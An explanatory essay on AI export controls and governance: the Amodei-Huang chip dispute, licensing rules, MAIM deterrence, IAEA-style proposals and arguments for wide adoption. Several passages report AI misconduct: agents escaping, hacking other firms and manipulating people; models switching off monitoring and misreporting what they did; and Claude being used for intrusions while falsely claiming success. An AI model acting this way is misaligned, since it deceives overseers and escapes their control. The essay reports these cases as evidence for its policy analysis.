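# Should AI be controlled like nuclear weapons or shared globally? The arguments and the record of past technology controls

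## The dispute over AI chips and AI models

Advanced AI runs on AI chips, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A handful of companies design them, and even fewer can manufacture them. Since 2022 the United States has required a government licence to send the best of these chips to China, and it has changed the terms several times. The changes reflect a disagreement about how to treat AI chips and AI models. Some people see them as a dangerous capability to be kept from rivals, much as governments try to keep the means of making nuclear weapons from spreading. Others think they are more like electricity or computers, and do the most good, both for the country that makes them and for everyone else, when companies sell them widely. Many people hold views between these two.

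Anthropic and Nvidia, the companies at the centre of the dispute, were already clashing in public over chip exports in May 2025, and the tone grew sharper in the first half of 2026. On 20 January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave an interview to Bloomberg's editor-in-chief at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Washington was then moving to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers. Amodei called this crazy and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He added that the sellers were in effect bragging that Boeing had made the casings, a jab at the argument that America wins so long as the world's AI runs on American hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published the same month, Amodei calls chips and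 the tools for making them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He estimates that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and expects the decisive period of AI development to fall within those years, so in his view selling chips now would give away the lead when it matters most.

In April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the Boeing line to Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until he resigned on 12 November 2026, as Nvidia announced. Huang said that comparing AI to any of those things was "lunacy". Patel then tried a more careful comparison, likening compute, the processing power available for training or running models, to enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which nobody ships around freely. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said that the thing was a chip, and one the Chinese could make themselves. In May, he told a Stanford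 class that the comparison with nuclear weapons was "stupid". Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports his reasoning that a billion people have Nvidia processors and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs.

That line works better as rhetoric than as an argument, because nobody proposes keeping the graphics cards in family computers from China. Amodei's comparison is also flawed, because an H200 is not a finished weapon. Patel's comparison with uranium is closer, since both chips and uranium are ingredients, and the interview becomes more interesting when he presses the point.

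The test case was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier and held back from public release. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Patel argued that American labs reached this level first because they have more compute, which could give defenders time to patch. He cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and pointed out that a million automated hackers are worse than a thousand. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a fairly mundane amount of fairly mundane hardware, which China has in abundance. He added that China's cheap energy lets it link together larger numbers of older chips, and that it has half the world's AI researchers. But Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have the most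 compute, and said nobody was advocating shipping everything to China at all times.

Both had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips, and Huang described China as the world's second-largest computing market, where Nvidia had lost a very large share. Anthropic sells the use of its models, and Chinese labs short of chips are weaker competitors. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's October 2026 share filing warned investors that tight regulation in the West could let rivals in less regulated places grow faster. Anthropic's interests are mixed, however, because Nvidia supplies it with chips and planned to invest in it. eWeek's *Davos 2026* reports that two months before Davos, Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic.

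### The borrowed vocabulary

Supporters of restrictions take much of their language from nuclear policy. Fissile material is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Producing it is the hardest part of building a bomb, which is why Patel chose it to stand for compute. Nonproliferation is policy to stop a weapon or dangerous capability from spreading. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. A state declares what it has, and inspectors count it.

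A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the few per cent a power station needs can enrich it further for a bomb, and the chips that train a model to read medical scans can train one to sort intelligence reports or steer a drone. A general-purpose technology is one used across most of the economy, such as electricity or computing. Huang used this idea when he told Patel that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and electricity. Patel answered that the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose, as are computers, so neither label is enough to determine what a government should do.

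### What a government could restrict

AI includes at least five things a government might try to restrict, and they differ greatly in how they can be controlled.

AI chips are physical objects, so someone who has one H200 cannot copy it to get a second. Each additional chip requires a place on a production line, plus memory, packaging and power. Nvidia and AMD design most of the AI chips on general sale, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, while Huawei depends on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer with older equipment.

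ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on chips, and a few American and Japanese firms dominate other steps in chipmaking. A chokepoint is a step that so few companies can perform that controlling it controls what follows. Patel's case relied heavily on the lithography chokepoint. He argued that without ASML's best machines, Chinese manufacturers would still be making "7-nanometre" chips while Nvidia moved several generations ahead. Huang thought Chinese manufacturers would advance anyway, and that chip design and networking matter more than how finely the circuits are printed.

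A trained model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models, the most capable at a given time, on servers they control. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone may download. The Chinese lab Moonshot did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which outranked most of the models American companies were offering. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of compute, but copying its weights takes almost none, and the developer can't recall the file once others have it.

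A developer that keeps a model's weights can still sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet. This is the easiest thing to withdraw, because the seller handles every request and can refuse it. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that since September 2025 the company had refused service to customers in China and to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies. Hosted access doesn't let customers copy the weights, but other developers can capture some of the model's value through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models, He's Against Selling Chips* (2026) describes the practice as fairly common in the industry and reports that Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of illicitly distilling its models.

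The last category is published research, the papers and code in which American and Chinese universities and companies explain how they build models. It is free to copy, and most of the field's basic methods are already public.

Weights and research can be copied at no cost, but chips and chip-making machines cannot, so it is consistent to oppose selling chips without seeking to ban open-weight models. In July 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities* (Chen, 2026) reported that Amodei rejected accusations of lobbying for such a ban. He objected instead to selling chips. Chhabra had told the Senate much the same, calling advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant factor that the United States could control. Huang wants open models to flourish and to run on Nvidia hardware. Many people are strict about one of the five and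 relaxed about another.

### How an export licence works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send goods, software or knowledge to certain foreign countries or persons. It is not necessarily a ban. For example, a server company in Texas might need a licence to sell 2,000 H200 chips to a cloud-computing firm in Hangzhou.

The company begins by finding out whether the chip is on the control list kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Entries describe goods by what they can do, not by brand. For AI chips the main measure is a score, called total processing performance: the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

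1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The rule of October 2023 drew the line at 4,800. The H200 is far over it.

Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the use, as well as on the listing. Many listed goods can go to a close ally without a licence, but an H200 bound for China needs one. The company must also check whether the Hangzhou firm, or anyone behind it, appears on the government's lists of restricted parties. Shipping the chips straight from the factory in Taiwan would not avoid the American rules, which cover many goods made abroad with American technology, including advanced AI chips.

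The company then applies, stating what it wants to send, who will receive it, where the chips will be located and what they will be used for. Commerce consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. The outcome depends less on the application than on the review policy, which is the starting position the government sets for its officials. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. A government can therefore open or close a trade without changing the list, as Washington roughly did in January 2026 when it moved the H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review.

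IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says US 'Selling Nuclear Weapons to North Korea'* lists the conditions for licences to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China. An outside laboratory must test the chips before export. China may receive no more than half as many as American customers buy. Nvidia must certify that there are enough chips for the American market, the buyer must have adequate security procedures, and nobody may use the chips for military purposes. Nvidia welcomed the terms as "a thoughtful balance".

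If the Texas company ships without a licence, or lies to get one, it faces civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. It can also lose the right to export at all. Individuals who wilfully break the rules risk up to 20 years in prison. The Hangzhou firm needs fresh permission to pass the chips on, but detecting an unauthorised transfer is the weak point. TechRadar's *I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea* mentions front companies, joint ventures and subcontractors, any of which can hide the real user.

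The procedure is designed for cases where an identifiable seller transfers an item at a specific time. Chips fit that description well, but hosted access to AI models fits it less well. Even so, in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. American export rules exempt published information, so they don't cover research that anyone can read.

### Danger, feasibility and price

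The dispute involves three questions: whether AI is dangerous enough to restrict, whether it can be restricted, and whether restriction is worth what would be lost. Participants often answer one of these when asked another. The nuclear comparison is powerful partly because the answer to all three is yes for nuclear weapons: they are catastrophic, their key ingredient is hard to make, and refusing to sell them sacrifices little legitimate trade. But someone can agree that AI is comparably dangerous without agreeing that it can be restricted or that restriction would be worth the losses.

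Huang conceded more about the danger than his language suggests. He said that finding bugs is what AI is supposed to do, and that he expected many defensive systems to monitor any powerful one. But when Patel asked how it could be good for Chinese companies to reach the next Mythos first, even on Nvidia hardware, Huang replied that it was not good, and "let's not let it happen". Amodei fears not only hacking but also mass surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons in the hands of a state that its own people could no longer remove.

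Most of what Huang said in April was about feasibility. If China already has enough chips, or soon will, refusing to sell it more achieves little, however dangerous AI may be. Huang spoke of Huawei shipping millions of chips, while The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* cites an analysis, used by Anthropic, that puts Huawei's total computing capacity in 2026 at four per cent of Nvidia's. Both could be true, since the number of chips doesn't measure how much each can do. Patel also pointed out a tension in Huang's case, which holds that Chinese buyers want Nvidia's chips because they are better, but would do just as well without them. Huang replied that people take the only choice they have, which explains why they would buy from Huawei but doesn't show that they would lose nothing by it.

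Huang was most comfortable discussing what the United States would lose by closing the Chinese market to American chips. Companies would lose sales, but he worried more that developers would learn to build for Chinese chips and then spread that practice to India, Africa and the Middle East. He blamed similar policies for driving American telecommunications companies out of most of the world. When Patel asked him to set aside the benefits of selling and say whether more compute in China was a potential harm, Huang talked about the harm of conceding the market.

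## The case for controlling AI like nuclear weapons

The argument for treating AI like nuclear weapons has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, help someone to cause one, or give one state a decisive military lead.
2. Once such a capability has spread, nobody can take it back.
3. Building it requires a scarce physical input that few can make.
4. So the holders of that input should deny it to rivals and malicious actors, and use the time gained to make AI safe or to reach agreements.

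The first three are claims of fact, but the fourth is a policy that depends on further assumptions: that denying the rival chips slows it down, that the side that gains time uses it well, and that the rival doesn't respond in a way that leaves everyone worse off.

### Hacking, biology and runaway agents

The strongest evidence of danger comes from hacking. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a few break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work. The case doesn't show how far the group would have got without AI. But Mythos followed within months, and *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign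 group ControlAI, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its framework, in one of its models. That is weaker than finding such capabilities, but OpenAI had previously been able to rule them out.

The evidence on biology is more mixed. In 2025 researchers published a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts. That summer, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI and 7 per cent of those without it completed the core series.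 The difference was not significant, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. AI models could therefore outscore experts on laboratory questions without making beginners competent at laboratory work. Both studies used models from 2025, which are well behind today's, and the trial provides little evidence about how much AI could help someone with training.

AI agents can also do damage that nobody asked for. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) give a chronology of that summer's incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Agents inside OpenAI began escaping in May, soon reached the internet, and hacked other companies in July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated people instead. These writers are not neutral, since they campaign against building superhuman AI, but OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the companies attacked, both published accounts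 of what happened.

In October, two more OpenAI models switched off safety alerts and monitoring while helping to repair a system, then gave answers that did not match what they had done, according to *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. OpenAI had no explanation yet.

Cutting the power is a poor safeguard against an escaped AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully do it fast enough to stop one. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres operating after they lost their grid connection.

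None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and estimates of how much worse things could get rest on judgement rather than experiment. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The median respondent put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5 per cent.

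Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill one another. His view is a reason to doubt the extinction estimates, but it hardly weakens the case for control, because anyone who fears human misuse has reason to care who holds the AI chips.

### The decisive lead

The military danger depends on AI taking over AI research. If models could do that research without people, a developer could run thousands of copies, and a lead of a few months might grow into one that nobody could close. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an "intelligence recursion" and say that most frontier companies are planning for one. It could produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster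 than others could counter them, and might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

Others doubt that the gap would grow so large. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that capabilities advanced at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind. They add that a country that fell behind could steal the leader's model and could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI would improve itself explosively at all.

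These are good reasons to think a decisive lead unlikely, but governments may act on the fear of one anyway. As Rendall and colleagues note, states that wrongly expected a first strike could still be quick to use force in a crisis. The belief can therefore be dangerous even if false, which is a reason to be cautious about spreading it.

### Why the argument comes down to chips

A developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, and it may not be able to protect unpublished weights from theft. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Ideas also leak. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs,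 and argues that rival AI teams would be close behind even with security on that scale.

A government that restricts a model too tightly can relax the rules next year, but it can't reverse a release, because copies of the weights can't be recalled. This is the strongest part of the case for control, though it applies better to weights than to chips. If a country stops selling chips, its customer may build its own chip industry, and that can't be undone either.

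Leaks are also why advocates of control focus so much on hardware. A thief who has the weights still needs chips to run them. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States. Frontier data centres are also hard to hide. They cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, putting them underground would be difficult.

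This may not last, because developers could learn to spread training over many smaller sites or do more with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that if states tried to deter one another from developing the most advanced AI, progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. The same progress could weaken chip controls. Most supporters of those controls would accept that, since they hope to gain a few years.

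Those years are valuable only if somebody uses them to work on safety. In one model of technology races in Hatz's review, races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, which suggests that a larger American lead would leave more room for care. But denying chips to China doesn't stop American companies from racing each other. Huxiu reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company could not let itself fall behind Anthropic and others while it waited for everyone to agree on limits. An export rule can't make the leader slow down, so supporters who want the time spent on safety also need domestic rules.

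### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the fullest attempt to build a policy on the nuclear model. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. Their plan has three parts.

The first part is nonproliferation, aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would treat advanced chips much as they treat enriched uranium, licensing sales and tracking where the chips go. Developers would guard their models' weights against theft and build in safeguards against misuse. The second part is competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips in the United States, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

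The third part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, on rival great powers, is the most controversial. The paper predicts that states will sabotage any foreign project that looks likely to produce superintelligence under one country's control. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

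Suppose American intelligence learns that a Chinese lab is about to hand its research over to thousands of AI agents. The US government might begin by secretly corrupting a training run. If the lab carried on, American hackers could openly attack its data centres or their power supply. The next steps up would be missile strikes on the data centres and then attacks on targets unrelated to AI. China could do the same to an American lab. If both governments expect this, neither has much to gain from racing to superintelligence alone.

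The authors reject a voluntary moratorium because it would give no one the means to detect or stop cheating. They also reject an American project to win a monopoly on AI, because it would invite the sabotage they predict. Such a project has support in Washington. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI that matches people across most tasks.

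MAIM relies on sabotaging an AI project before it succeeds. Its Cold War namesake, mutual assured destruction, threatens retaliation after an attack, so it requires weapons that survive the attack and knowledge of who launched it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore argue that critics who hold MAIM to the standards of nuclear retaliation are asking for things it doesn't need.

### Vague red lines

MAIM requires each side to know what the other is doing and which actions will bring an attack. Critics think they will know neither. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step seems to justify a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". They add that a rival might hide its data centres, and that even if it worked in the open, outsiders might be unable to judge how dangerous its models were.

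In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that governments should stop frontier development much earlier. It notes that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that a model can gain abilities after training, for instance when someone gives it better tools. Foreign spies would find these abilities even harder to predict. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

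Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM's red line is a large fleet of AI systems building their successors without people. They cite projections that such a process would take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and respond. They also think a red line can be inexact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tried to find out. A state can also use early, limited sabotage to show a rival that it has gone too far. They say security at most labs is so lax that capable states can already see what the labs are doing.

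The answer on ambiguity is fairly convincing, since states do live with vague threats. The answer on visibility is weaker because it relies on poor security, which the nonproliferation part of the plan is meant to fix. Delaney points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want labs to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch them. Those labs would need security that stops terrorists but still lets Chinese intelligence in, which would be difficult to design.

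Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. MIRI points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If someone corrupts a lab's training run, the lab can go back to an earlier copy. In the war games MIRI describes, the two sides sabotaged each other and both kept going, only more slowly. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is still useful if it slows a bid for dominance and forces the bidder to spend heavily on defences. They add that their critics are mostly describing the dangers of any race to superintelligence, which would exist with or without a plan for them.

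Delaney puts rough numbers on whether events will go as the theory predicts, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives 60 per cent that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, 60 per cent that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war:

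0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

The inputs are one person's guesses, but the calculation shows how a theory can be plausible at every step and still unlikely overall. It leaves out what happens if the theory fails halfway, with China attacking and the United States refusing to back down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a related failure, in which an important decision-maker has never absorbed the theory and so doesn't anticipate the threat.

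Frelinger and Mueller (2026), analysts at RAND, an American research institute, would rather avoid threats of this kind. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose that the United States make itself hard to hurt with AI, whoever gets ahead, instead of racing or restricting the pace of development. This approach needs no red lines, but it does little about the risk of an AI escaping everyone's control.

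### An IAEA for AI

"Control AI like nuclear weapons" can mean at least three policies. A government can deny its rivals the means to develop AI while continuing to develop it itself. It can join every other government in accepting inspection by an international agency. Or it can agree with its rivals that they will all stop at some point. The chip controls are an example of the first policy. MAIM is an attempt to reach something like the third by threat.

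OpenAI made the best-known proposal for an international agency to oversee AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who were then leading the company, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and limit how they released their models. The three suggested tracking computing power and energy use to find these projects. They wanted individual countries, rather than the agency, to decide questions such as what an AI may say.

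OpenAI returned to the subject in September 2026, when it asked the United States to lead global standards for frontier and self-improving AI, according to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman then told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable.

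In October, Altman described three possible endings for AI to his staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk. Governments could set up a body like the IAEA, the leading labs could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. Huxiu reports that he leaned towards the first and opposed the last. Under the first, developers could continue their research but would have to accept inspections and safety limits once a model reached a set level of ability.

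By the end of November, Altman and Brockman wanted more than inspection. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they were calling on AI labs to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. This comes close to a mutual limit, but between companies rather than states.

OpenAI's statements are hard to act on. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine the company's pace. A month later, he told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind. The two remarks are consistent if he thinks the company can slow down without falling behind only under a rule that binds everyone, which is the usual argument for such a rule. But that reasoning leaves OpenAI racing until somebody else creates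 the rule.

Governments had shown little interest in controlling AI this way. The historian Niall Ferguson notes in a June 2026 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, that the White House had asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. The American centre that tests AI models had a budget of $10 million, less than a top lab pays a single senior researcher. An international inspectorate would need American companies to admit foreign inspectors when their own government had barely sought to inspect them. But The Information reports that by October the administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence.

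Critics also doubt that the nuclear model fits AI. Hatz collects several objections, including that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a narrow class of weapon, that outsiders can't easily detect it, and that private companies do most of the work on it. She replies that nuclear history can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but it only justifies studying the IAEA, not copying it.

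### A limit for everyone

The third policy goes back at least to 2023, when Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI. Countries that signed would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. MIRI's later work puts the limit on hardware. Governments would monitor the production of advanced chips, or their concentration in large data centres, and act long before anyone had a model capable of running AI research. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI. A limit on hardware would be easier to check than a limit on intelligence, because inspectors can count chips, whereas nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's intelligence.

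Milder versions start from diplomacy. Ferguson wants a détente between the United States and China built on AI arms control, as in the 1960s and 1970s, when the superpowers limited their arsenals but remained rivals. He saw little sign of an agreement. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, another RAND essay, proposes that the two countries reassure each other through mutual restraint and become more resilient instead of threatening preventive war.

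### Denying a rival and bargaining with it

Denying rivals chips and seeking agreements with them can support each other. A country short of chips has a reason to negotiate, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect pressure to bring reluctant states into talks. Amodei seems to want both. He opposes selling chips to China, and in September 2026 he called for international cooperation to "pace" frontier AI development, as Franzen reports.

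But the two can also interfere with each other. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one of the studies in Hatz's review, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and a rival will not see any AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could find evidence of such a motive in the White House framework that Ferguson quotes, which refers to a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance".

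MAIM's logic makes the problem worse. As Delaney stresses, states turn to sabotage because they fear the size of the gap between their AI and a rival's, and effective chip controls widen that gap. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right about how great powers behave, successfully denying chips to China makes sabotage more likely, unless the United States also convinces Beijing that it will not use its lead to seek dominance. That may be why their nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at terrorists, since denying them chips does not require any such reassurance.

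Refusing to sell chips to China gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to sell them once China accepts inspections. If it intends never to sell, China gets nothing from agreeing and has good reason to build data centres with its own chips. American officials know less about those chips, so a treaty would have to start with finding them.

Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it into doing so. A supporter of denial could answer that this is the best time to get ahead, because China is not yet trying its hardest. However, the nuclear history Hatz describes gives some reason to doubt that a commanding lead would make agreement easier, since the superpowers accepted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons only after each could destroy the other.

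## The case for selling and sharing AI widely

People who want AI sold and shared widely give several reasons. Foreign customers help pay for research. AI raises living standards only where people use it. Customers who rely on American chips have less reason to build their own. And if a few companies and governments hold all the AI, everyone else depends on their goodwill. The last two reasons are in tension, because Nvidia hopes that foreign customers will stay dependent on it, while many of those customers' governments want AI shared so that they won't have to depend on anyone.

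"Sharing" also covers four different transactions, and few arguments support all of them. A company that sells a chip gives up control of it, and the buyer can use it for years. A company that rents out compute keeps the chip. A Chinese developer can rent a cluster in Malaysia and train a model on it much as if it owned the machines, but the chips never enter China and the owner can end the contract. A developer can also offer hosted access to its model, which it can cut off, or release the weights, which it can't take back.

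### Paying for research

Designing a frontier chip costs about the same whether the company sells a thousand or a million of them. If the design costs F, each chip costs c to make, and the company sells n chips, the average cost per chip is

F/n + c.

Suppose a chip costs $2 billion to design and $5,000 per unit to make (these figures are invented). The average cost per chip is $15,000 if the company sells 200,000 chips and $7,000 if it sells a million. Sales to foreign buyers therefore make chips cheaper for American buyers, and the profits help pay for the next design. Huang told Patel that any additional sale was good for the American technology industry, which he thinks has to win at every layer, from energy and chips to applications.

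This argument works only if foreign sales come on top of domestic ones. Patel's interview also touched on bottlenecks at TSMC and in the supply of memory. When the factories are full, a chip sold to Hangzhou is unavailable to a customer in Texas, so Nvidia sells the same number of chips and its revenue barely changes. Huang said that American labs get the first chance to buy. That protects them, but it also means sales to China add to Nvidia's research budget only when there is spare capacity. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of racing to build AI, cites some evidence against the argument from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, whose study of thirty firms found that chip controls had not harmed innovation. However, the study dates from 2024, and losing a market could take longer than that to affect research.

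Open-weight models also help research by letting outsiders do some of it. A hospital can train a downloaded model further on its own records without sending them abroad, and a security researcher can examine the model in ways that hosted access doesn't allow. Huang stressed security, saying he expects thousands of other AI agents to surround any powerful one and keep it safe. He thinks the start-ups building those agents need open models, many of which come from China. He also credits researchers short of compute with "extremely smart algorithms", which others can copy once a lab publishes them.

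That is a good reason to publish models but a poor one to sell chips. If scarcity made Chinese labs inventive, American labs owe some of the benefit to the controls Huang opposes. Some outsiders will also strip out a model's safeguards, and the developer can do much less about that once it has published the weights.

Widespread use can improve a model. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, says in *Two Loops* (2026) that open models let Chinese companies put AI cheaply into factories, logistics networks and robots. These systems produce data about the physical world, which developers can use to improve the models. The commission sees this as a threat because American chip controls target training and do little about data from factories. It also warns that American models could lose the global user base, and with it the power to set technical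 standards.

### Adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that great powers rise by adopting general-purpose technologies, whoever invents them. He summarises his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only as firms in every industry adopted it. It is hard for one country to monopolise all the inventions in such a broad technology, but a country can train large numbers of engineers to apply it. Ding contrasts his view with "leading sector" theory, which holds that a country gets ahead by monopolising invention in a few fast-growing industries.

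Ding uses Japan as a warning. In the late twentieth century, prominent American thinkers and policymakers warned that Japan's lead in semiconductors and consumer electronics threatened their country's economic leadership. Ding looked at total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy gets out of a given amount of labour and capital. Japan's productivity grew as fast as America's in the industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in those that used it intensively. Japan's productivity growth stalled in the 1990s, which Ding attributes partly to this failure to spread the technology. He makes a similar point about the Soviet Union, which could pioneer inventions but had no markets to spread them.

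Ding thinks American controls on AI chips repeat the leading-sector mistake, and that Washington should concentrate on getting AI used throughout its own economy. This doesn't imply that the United States should sell chips to China, and it could even support the opposite conclusion. If the balance of power depends on widespread use, then chips that let thousands of Chinese firms run AI models may matter more than the chips that train one frontier model, and a government worried about Chinese power should restrict both.

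One answer to this, from Ding's theory, is that skills and institutions determine how fast AI spreads, so withholding hardware would do little to slow it. Open models also need less compute to run than to train. But the technological revolutions Ding studied unfolded over decades, and none involved a technology that could do its own research, while supporters of control worry about the next few years. Ding's history may be a poor guide if AI models soon take over AI research, but otherwise it is probably a better guide than the comparison with nuclear weapons.

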